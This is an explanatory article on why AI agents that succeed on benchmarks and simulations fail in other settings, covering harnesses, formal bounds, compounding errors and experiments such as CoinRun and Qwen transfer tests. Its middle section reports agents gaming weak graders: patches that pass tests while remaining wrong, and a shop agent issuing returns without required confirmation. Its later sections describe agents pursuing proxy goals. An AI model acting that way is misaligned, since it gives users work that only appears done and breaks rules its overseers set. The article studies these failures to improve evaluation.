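# Why AI agents that succeed in benchmarks and simulations fail in other settings

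## Agents, environments and what it means to generalise

An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps towards a goal. Most current agents are language models connected to tools, which do jobs such as repairing software or answering a shop's customers; others control robots. An agent's environment is everything it observes and acts on, such as a code repository, a website, a kitchen or a customer. Developers mostly train and test agents in closed environments, where a computer can reset the scene after each attempt and score the result automatically. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks of this kind with a scoring rule. The same agents are then used in settings where inputs are garbled, facts are missing and rules change. The problem of generalisation is how much of their measured skill they keep in these settings. Roboticists have worked on it for decades, and it now arises for language-model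 agents as well.

### Models, harnesses and policies

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the software a model needs around it before it can act, called the harness. At minimum, the harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the action specified in the reply, feeds the result back as new text, and repeats this loop until the task ends. It also supplies the tools, memory, standing instructions and limits, such as which actions need a person's approval. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the environment are outside the harness, though the boundary between model and harness is a little blurred because developers also train models inside particular harnesses.

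Scores depend heavily on the harness. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. These scores represent one and six successes out of 50 tasks, and the runs did not have matched computing budgets, so the sixfold ratio is weak evidence. Gertler and colleagues also cite a controlled comparison on 169 coding tasks, in which a package of harness changes raised the number of full solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. A benchmark score therefore describes a model and a harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, also defines the thing being tested as this combination.

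An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) contrasts a policy with a plan, which lists actions in order and fails when one of them does not work as intended. A policy covers every situation the agent might be in.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. In the version that Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used, the agent attempts each training task eight times. Every attempt leaves a record of actions and observations, and at the end the environment returns a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether, say, the apple ended up in the fridge. A learning algorithm then changes the weights so that expected reward rises. In its basic form the change follows the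 average, over attempts, of

R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the reward for the whole attempt, aₜ the action at step t, sₜ everything the agent had seen by then, and π the policy. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. Each action in a successful attempt gets a push upwards, and the actions in an attempt with zero reward get none. (Xi and colleagues used a refinement called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task with one another.)

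The method scales so well because no person has to judge the individual steps, but a sound step and a lucky one get the same credit. Over many attempts, training tends to remove useless steps. It does not remove a habit that works only because of a quirk of the training environment, since that habit is rewarded there every time.

### One coding task from start to finish

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the task format that most research on coding agents still uses. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

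The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the repository, which averages 438,000 lines. It returns a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The evaluation software applies the patch and runs two sorts of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must now pass, as evidence that the patch fixed the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which already passed on the old code, must still pass as evidence that the patch broke nothing else. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) explains that the fail-to-pass tests typically come from the developer's own pull request, so the snapshot given to the agent doesn't include them. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

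One of the tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that the heading "Other Parameters" was badly formatted when a certain setting was on, and had pointed to the suspect code. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, received the issue and the files that the developers had changed in their own fix. It edited the right function, but its patch behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the developers' fix checks the setting before formatting the heading. The patch failed because one hidden test builds the documentation with the setting off and compares the output.

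In the original SWE-bench experiments in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked, Anthropic reports a rise from 40% to more than 80% within a year. With scores that high, it is more important to know what a pass establishes than it was when models failed almost every task.

### A shop and a household

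Unlike a repository, a customer can change the situation while the agent is working. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written rulebook and 15 tools for reading and changing the records, and it talks with a customer. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see.

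In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The rulebook allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If only one is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. However the conversation goes, the grader checks at the end that the database shows exactly one change, the return of the bottle, and that the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If either check fails, the reward is 0.

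Customers phrase the same request differently each time, and models' responses vary too, so testers repeat each task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k attempts. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds three times in four on every task, pass@3 is 98% but pass^3 is only 42%. Pass@3 may matter more to a programmer who can discard bad patches, but pass^3 is closer to what a shop serving many customers can expect.

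*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulator for household tasks. In its text version, the agent reads a short description of what is in front of it and types commands to do things such as open a drawer or heat an object. To put a washed apple in the fridge, it has to find the apple, which may mean searching cupboards, then wash it in the sink and carry it to the fridge. The text covers only the agent's present location and the effect of its last action, so an agent that keeps no record of its search may open the same cupboard twice.

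### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations but never the state itself. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) formulates the simulated shop as a POMDP, and a coding task also fits this description.

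| Part | What it is | In the shop | In a coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Everything that is the case, seen or unseen | The database and what the customer wants | All the files and how they behave when run |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Call a tool, write to the customer | Read, edit and run files, submit a patch |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | A return changes an order; a question draws a reply that varies | An edit changes a file |
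| Rewards | A number for how well things went | 1 if the database and messages are right, otherwise 0 | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Observations | What the agent sees, with a probability for each state | Tool outputs, the customer's messages | File contents, error messages |

A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows why the hidden state matters. Four squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. The goal is square 3, and the other three squares look identical. A robot's move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall at each end stops it. The robot starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, moves east and does not see the goal. The probability that it is on square 1 is now 10%, and squares 2 and 4 have 45% each. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, square 4 has 74%, so the sensible next move is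 west. A robot without memory could never work this out, because squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same to it.

Suppose someone waxes the floor, so that a move succeeds only half the time, but the robot still assumes a success rate of 0.9. It again calculates a 74% chance that it is on square 4, and turns west. With the correct rate of 0.5, the chance that it is on square 4 is only 17%, and the chance that it is on square 1 or 2 is 83%. Turning west therefore usually takes the robot away from the goal, although nothing it has observed looks unusual.

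Changed rules of this kind alter the transitions. They can also alter the rewards, as when a shop stops counting a refund made without the customer's confirmation as good service, or the available actions, as when a tool is removed. Noise, such as a typo in a request or a corridor that looks like a corner, mostly alters the observations. It also affects the transitions when actions become unreliable, such as a tool call that sometimes fails. Missing information reduces how much the agent observes of an otherwise unchanged environment, so the agent has to find out the rest. In a POMDP, asking a question is an ordinary action that takes time and provides information. An agent that has only received complete requests has had little reason to learn when to ask.

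Several parts of an environment can change at once. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Weather and lighting change its observations, the road surface changes the transitions, and a different journey changes the reward.

### Four tests of generalisation

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in which an agent was trained or tested and those it encounters later. Studies of generalisation create these shifts deliberately, and the size of the shift varies considerably between studies.

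The mildest test of generalisation gives an agent new tasks in the same environment, with the same tools, rules and observation format. Agents often do well on such tests. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. ALFWorld extends this kind of test by setting some tasks in rooms whose layouts did not appear in training.

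A perturbation test keeps the task and makes one controlled change that leaves it solvable, such as a misspelt request or a tool call that fails once. Kirk and colleagues mention a suite of robot-control tasks that varies object colours and the camera angle. Since everything else stays the same, the tester can attribute a consistent drop in score to the change. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the change beforehand.

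A held-out environment is one used for testing and never for training. Its commands, the format of its observations and the background knowledge it requires may all be new to the agent. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The label "held-out" is more reliable for a small model with a documented training run than for a commercial model, whose developer may have trained it on something very similar.

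The last test is the real setting. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) takes a step towards it by comparing real people with simulated customers on 165 τ-bench tasks, though the shop and its orders are still simulated. A full move from simulation to reality usually changes the transitions, observations and starting states together, as Kirk and colleagues point out, while the goal stays the same. This test matters most to a user, but it is also the hardest to learn from, because a failure could have come from any of those changes.

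The generalisation gap is an agent's performance in the familiar environment minus its performance in a different one. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.6 on WebShop (online shopping) and 26.6 on ALFWorld (household tasks), a gap of 2.0 points. After training on WebShop, it scored 86.5 there and 24.1 on ALFWorld, a gap of 62.4 points. Nearly all of the increase in the gap came from the higher WebShop score, as the ALFWorld score fell by only 2.5 points.

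So a small gap doesn't by itself show that an agent is good. An agent that acts at random will tend to have a gap of zero, and a gap also shrinks when the second environment happens to be easier. Environments can also score agents differently. For example, WebShop gives partial credit, while ALFWorld is all or nothing. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at performance in the new setting and using the gap as a supplement, which seems right because users want an agent that works in the new setting, however well it did in the old one.

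### Three reasons why a high score may not carry over

The agent may lack the skill it needs in other settings. The WebShop score of 86.5 is a fair measure of what that model could do in WebShop, but not of its competence at multi-step tasks in general.

An agent may also succeed on a benchmark because its model memorised the answers during training. SWE-bench draws on public repositories, so a model's training data can contain both the issue and the accepted fix, a problem known as contamination.

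Or the grader may have measured the wrong thing. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a SWE-bench task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y, but the original test covers only the case where both have gaps. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each input separately and stopped with an error if the resulting lengths differed, so it passed the test but failed on data where only x had a gap. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw in the shop, where an agent can earn full reward after issuing a return without the confirmation that the rulebook requires. Graders can also reject good solutions. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking task from the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules that served the customer better than the expected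 answer, but the benchmark marked it as a failure.

These explanations call for different checks. New tasks in the same environment will catch an agent that relied on memory, but an agent with real skill limited to that environment will pass them and fail only in a held-out environment. Both checks can miss a weak grader if the tests for the new tasks check as little as the old ones did. Detecting a weak grader takes better tests or people who read the agent's work. Yu and colleagues used both, and also fixed the software that reads the test logs. They found 345 wrong patches that two SWE-bench leaderboards had counted as correct.

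## Theory: why success in one environment does not settle behaviour in another

A high score does not determine how an agent will act in other settings, even when the grader is sound and the model has memorised nothing. Training and testing compare policies by the reward they earn in one environment, where very different policies can earn the same reward.

### Many policies with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Because the process selects only for that performance, arbitrary details, such as the random seed that fixes the starting weights, decide which of these models it returns. D'Amour and colleagues found that in image recognition, language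 processing and medical prediction, models that differed only in such details could behave very differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness.

Their models give one answer per input, but the idea also applies to agents. Suppose a robot has to open doors with keypads. In training, every door opens with code A. In use, half of the doors open with A and half with B, and all the doors look the same.

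| Policy | Doors opened in training | Doors opened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 100% | 50% |
| Press A, and if the door stays shut press B | 100% | 100% |

The policies differ only in what they do after A fails, and in training A never fails. More training on the same doors would not favour one policy over another, because the robot would never face a failed A and so could not be rewarded for pressing B afterwards. What the robot does at its first B door depends on how its network happens to generalise from the training doors.

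Some models fail instead because the training data reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. In the door example, by contrast, the better policy gives up no training reward. Retraining with several seeds helps to distinguish these cases, because a defect in the data should appear in every model, whereas underspecification produces models that differ. The test is not conclusive, since underspecified training may still lead to the same simple policy with every seed, such as always pressing A.

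### Uncertainty about the environment as a hidden state

A robot that knew each door's code would not need a second attempt. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) formalises this observation. It starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP in which the agent sees the full state. The agent's training experience D is compatible with many MDPs, so a rational agent would hold a belief P(M | D), the probability of each candidate environment M given that experience.

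Now imagine that each episode begins with a random draw of one environment from this belief. The environment stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent sees the ordinary state s but never M. The full state is the pair (M, s), half of which is hidden, so the task has become a POMDP even though the agent sees everything there is to see in any one environment. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is something the agent has not learned. They prove that if the belief starts from a correct prior, a policy π can expect the same reward in the new setting as in this POMDP:

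J(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

The best policy for the new setting is therefore the best policy for the POMDP, and such policies usually rely on memory and on gathering information. In the door example, pressing A may open the door, and it also tests which door this is. Suppose the robot's belief is 90% A and 10% B. Pressing A and then B takes 1.1 presses on average. A robot without memory cannot follow that sequence, so the best it can do is choose a code at random on every press. If it presses A with probability q, it needs 0.9/q + 0.1/(1−q) presses on average. The minimum is 1.6 presses, at q = 0.75. The robot that always presses A never gets through the 10% of doors that need B.

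Ghosh and colleagues found the same behaviour in an agent trained to guess the label of a clothing photograph, with another guess after each mistake. A standard algorithm learned to give each image one fixed label, so on unfamiliar photographs it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated a wrong label for the rest of the episode. An agent that eliminated rejected labels had the same training score but did better on the new photographs.

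The best policy can even include actions that are never the best choice in any single environment. In another of their examples, a robot must find the otters in a zoo it has not visited. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows of each enclosure, and peeking works 95% of the time. The robot has learned to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so the map is better in all of them and the robot learns not to peek. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been better. Asking a customer a clarifying question can be the right choice for the same reason.

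To approximate the epistemic POMDP, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping random samples of game levels and penalised them for disagreeing. With 200 training levels per game, this method beat a standard algorithm on new levels of three video games and matched it on a fourth. The researchers also suggest that domain randomisation (training on many random variations of a simulation) may work partly because it introduces hidden information of this kind.

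All of this depends on the robot's prior. A thousand doors that open with A give no hint that B exists, so that possibility has to come from the robot's designers or from earlier training. If the real code is C, pressing A and then B fails too.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory can limit how much worse a classifier does when its inputs change. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. With high probability,

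new error ≤ old error + ½d + 4√[(2V log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

- The old error is the share of inputs from the training domain that the classifier gets wrong.
- The divergence d measures how different the two sets of inputs are, as far as this type of classifier can detect. Take any two classifiers of the type and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain; d is twice the largest difference. Estimating it takes inputs from both domains but no correct answers.
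- The square-root term allows for estimating d from only m inputs per domain. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ.
- The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier of the type can achieve. If it is large, no classifier does well in both domains, and training in the old one alone is hopeless.

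Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in problems like spam, where people receive different mail but mostly agree on what counts as junk. In the door example, λ is large. The robot's task can be treated as a single yes-or-no question about whether a door takes A. The doors look alike, so d is 0, and the old error is also 0. Any fixed answer is wrong for half of the doors in use, so λ is 0.5. Without the sampling term, the bound is 50%, which equals the error of always pressing A.

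The new doors differ from the old ones only in what opens them, so a developer could photograph thousands of them without detecting the change. Estimating λ therefore requires correct answers from the new setting. The same applies when a shop changes its refund rules but its customers keep writing the same messages.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. For a simple classifier with V = 10, samples of 10,000 inputs per domain and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 0.57, and large neural networks have a far higher V. The bound also assumes that inputs do not depend on earlier answers. An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so one mistake can take it into situations that neither set of inputs contains.

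### From an imperfect simulator to reality

The simulation lemma deals with sequences of actions. It compares the total reward of one policy in two environments that share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards and transition probabilities, such as a simulator and the real setting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it,

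|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the simulator's largest error in expected reward, and ε_T is its largest error in next-state probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the simulator puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, ε_T is 0.02, because the sum counts that 1% once where it is missing and once where it is extra. The 2 in the denominator cancels this double counting.

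At γ = 0.99 the transition term is 4,950 × ε_T. With 1% of the probability misplaced it reaches 99, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing, since no two policies can differ by more than 100 anyway. Part of the problem is the usual proof, which lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

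1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

and they prove that no smaller one holds in general. Developers usually also pick the policy that does best in the simulator, and this doubles the possible loss: the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate a better one. The table shows the largest possible loss out of 100, with rewards simulated perfectly.

| Probability misplaced at each step | Usual lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound | The same, for a policy chosen in the simulator |
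|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.8 | 99.5 |
| 2% | no guarantee | 66.4 | no guarantee |

A walking robot illustrates the worst case. It earns 1 per step while upright and never falls in simulation. In reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up, so its expected total drops from 100 to about 50. A robot that falls just as often but gets up one step later loses about 1 point. The simulator's error ε_T is the same for both robots, so the lemma's bound has to cover the larger loss. An empty guarantee is therefore not evidence that a policy will fail, and many policies may transfer well from simulators with errors far above 1%.

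### How small errors compound

The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which every step has to be right. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes N steps with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, and at 97%, about 22%. A new environment that raises the error rate per step from 1% to 3% therefore removes nearly two thirds of the successes on such a task, though the change would hardly be noticeable in any single action.

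Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results fitted a model in which the risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need for the task. The results came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close to the prediction given the noise in the data. People's success rate declined more slowly with task length than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

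Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure per step falls during a task. The data may not support that conclusion either, because the average risk across tasks can fall while the risk within each task stays the same. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5% but is about 1.1% after 50 steps, because almost all the tasks still running are the easier ones. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves fitted to such data are compatible even with a risk that rises within every task.

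Zhao measured the effect directly by giving the model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. The model got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Steps can therefore be harder inside a longer task, and pᴺ then overestimates the chance of success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of short tasks. It solved 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, compared with the 33% expected if errors were independent.

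The formula treats a run as lost at the first error, so it underestimates success when the agent can notice and undo errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with made-up but plausible numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run containing an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing for good. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% do.

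Theory about agents that learn by copying an expert shows the same contrast. Such an agent sees only the states that the expert reaches, so a mistake can take it to a state for which it has no example. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that if the agent never recovers, its expected loss over H steps can grow with H². With a 1% error rate per step, it loses on average about 11 of 50 steps and 37 of 100. If each mistake affected only one step, it would lose on average half a step and one step. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes conditions under which the loss grows only in proportion to H. Mistakes must be recoverable, and the learner must be able to ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches by itself.

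To recover, an agent must also notice that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample included only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover in general. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, but they did worse at long chains of preparation when no message prompted them. An agent that refunds the wrong customer may get no sign of its mistake, unlike one that enters a wrong code on a keypad and gets an immediate signal.

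### What an agent must have learned to adapt to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, conclude that an agent that succeeds under a wide range of shifts must have learned a causal model. Such a model describes which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to work out the effect of changing any of them.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent chooses optimally under every shift in a large set, one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward from its choices. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstructed model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

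To illustrate the proof with the doors, suppose the robot now gets one press per door, and 20% of doors take B. Someone resets a randomly chosen share q of all doors to B and tells the robot what q is. The share of doors that take B is then q + 0.2(1 − q), and the robot should switch from A to B once this exceeds one half, which happens when q passes 37.5%. An observer who sees it switch there can calculate that its policy reflects the 20% figure, without looking inside the robot. If the switching point also moves when somebody repaints the doors, the policy treats colour as a cause of the code. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the whole model. "Learned" here means only that the policy contains this information; the robot need not store it in any recognisable form.

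The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of these. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. Otherwise one fixed rule would do everywhere.
- The decision affects the reward directly, without first changing the environment. A diagnosis fits this description, but most of what a coding agent or a robot does is excluded.
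- The result holds for almost all environments, the exceptions being those whose probabilities happen to cancel exactly.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This makes the conclusion stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over several steps. It also shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate step can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities.

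Some training data therefore cannot produce a robust agent, whatever the algorithm. Suppose that most red doors in training take code B. A caretaker may set the codes by colour, or may paint the doors according to their codes. The statistics are the same either way, but repainting a door changes its code only in the first case. Without further assumptions, an agent cannot tell the two cases apart by observation alone. It needs data from doors that somebody has repainted, or knowledge from elsewhere. However, real agents rarely need to withstand every possible shift, and an agent that faces only a few can manage with a much less complete model.

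### What pretraining supplies, and what remains open

Language-model agents have knowledge from before any training on doors or shops, because the underlying model has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, including manuals, bug reports and accounts of things going wrong. That text contains many descriptions of keypads rejecting a code, so an agent may well try another code or ask someone, even if its later training contained only A doors. In Ghosh and colleagues' terms, pretraining supplies the prior. This prior can leave much less undetermined than narrow training alone, so an argument about a robot that has seen only A doors does not transfer directly to a language model.

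Some evidence suggests that a model trained to predict can learn more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt cite a small model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. But Othello has only a few fixed rules, and whether large language models reason causally about messier subjects is still disputed.

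Pretraining also teaches general knowledge much better than local facts. The training text does not contain the code for a particular door or the refund rule a shop adopted last week, so the agent has to find these out. Further training in a narrow environment may weaken its habit of checking such facts if checking takes time and never earns extra reward there.

How much this matters for a given agent is an empirical question. The bounds limit how large the loss can be but don't predict its actual size, and the causal theorem doesn't show which shifts an imperfect agent will fail on or how common those shifts are. The 50-point drop in the door example came from assuming that half of the doors take B. If one door in a hundred did, always pressing A would still work 99% of the time.

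## Experiments that train in one environment and test in another

Researchers measured generalisation in video games before measuring it in language models. Games are useful for this because a program can generate thousands of levels and the experimenter can change one feature at a time.

### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested game-playing agents on new levels, although the common practice was to test them on the levels used for training. They built CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the right-hand end. The coin is the only source of reward. Each agent was a neural network whose only input was the screen image. Some agents trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. All of them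 then played new levels from the same generator.

| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

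The new levels had the same rules, graphics and goal as the old ones, so the gap measures only how much an agent had overfitted to its training levels. With 100 training levels, the gap was about 33 points for both networks, but the deeper network needed far fewer levels to close it. Randomly overriding some of the agent's actions during training also helped, more than any standard remedy for overfitting that the researchers tried. In a second game, where agents navigated random mazes, even an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved only 87% of new ones, compared with 99% of those it had trained on.

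Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Larger networks again did better on new levels.

The Procgen researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the attempt. Many older video-game benchmarks worked roughly like this. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

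### The moved coin

Training on more levels does not help if every level has the same quirk. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. This is a case of underspecification, because an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that just heads right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the usual levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

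Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Either failure could produce a low score, but the experiment separates them because only the coin moves and the obstacles stay the same.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To check this, the researchers made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

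An agent that ignores the coin still collects it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In the original experiment, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

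A little variation in the coin's position during training helped agents generalize. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could then find coins anywhere in the level.

Two further experiments produced different mistakes:

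- An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered.
- Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless.

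These experiments used small networks in two-dimensional games, and the researchers chose each change to separate two goals that had coincided during training. The results therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen under ordinary changes. "Goal" here also only describes the behaviour, and other descriptions may fit it too.

### Five environments for language-model agents

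Language models can draw on their pretraining, so they might depend less on the quirks of one environment than these game agents did. Xi and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which have about 7 and 3 billion parameters. They used WebShop, ALFWorld and three other environments. In those three, the agent answers questions using a search engine (SearchQA), makes items from the game Minecraft by combining ingredients (TextCraft), or follows instructions in a simulated grid of rooms (BabyAI).

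They first divided the tasks within each environment into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. After training only on easy tasks, the 7B model improved on hard tasks in all five environments. In ALFWorld its score on hard tasks rose from 21.4 to 89.7. Training on hard tasks raised it to 94.6, so training on easy tasks produced 93% of the gain from training on hard ones. The proportion was about the same in WebShop and BabyAI, but only 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. Training on easy tasks and then on hard ones usually gave the best overall results, though in WebShop the 7B model did better with all the tasks mixed together.

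Transfer to other environments was much weaker. In the table, each row after the first shows the 7B model's scores after training in one environment, with its score in that environment in bold. Scores are averages over eight attempts at each test task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
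| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

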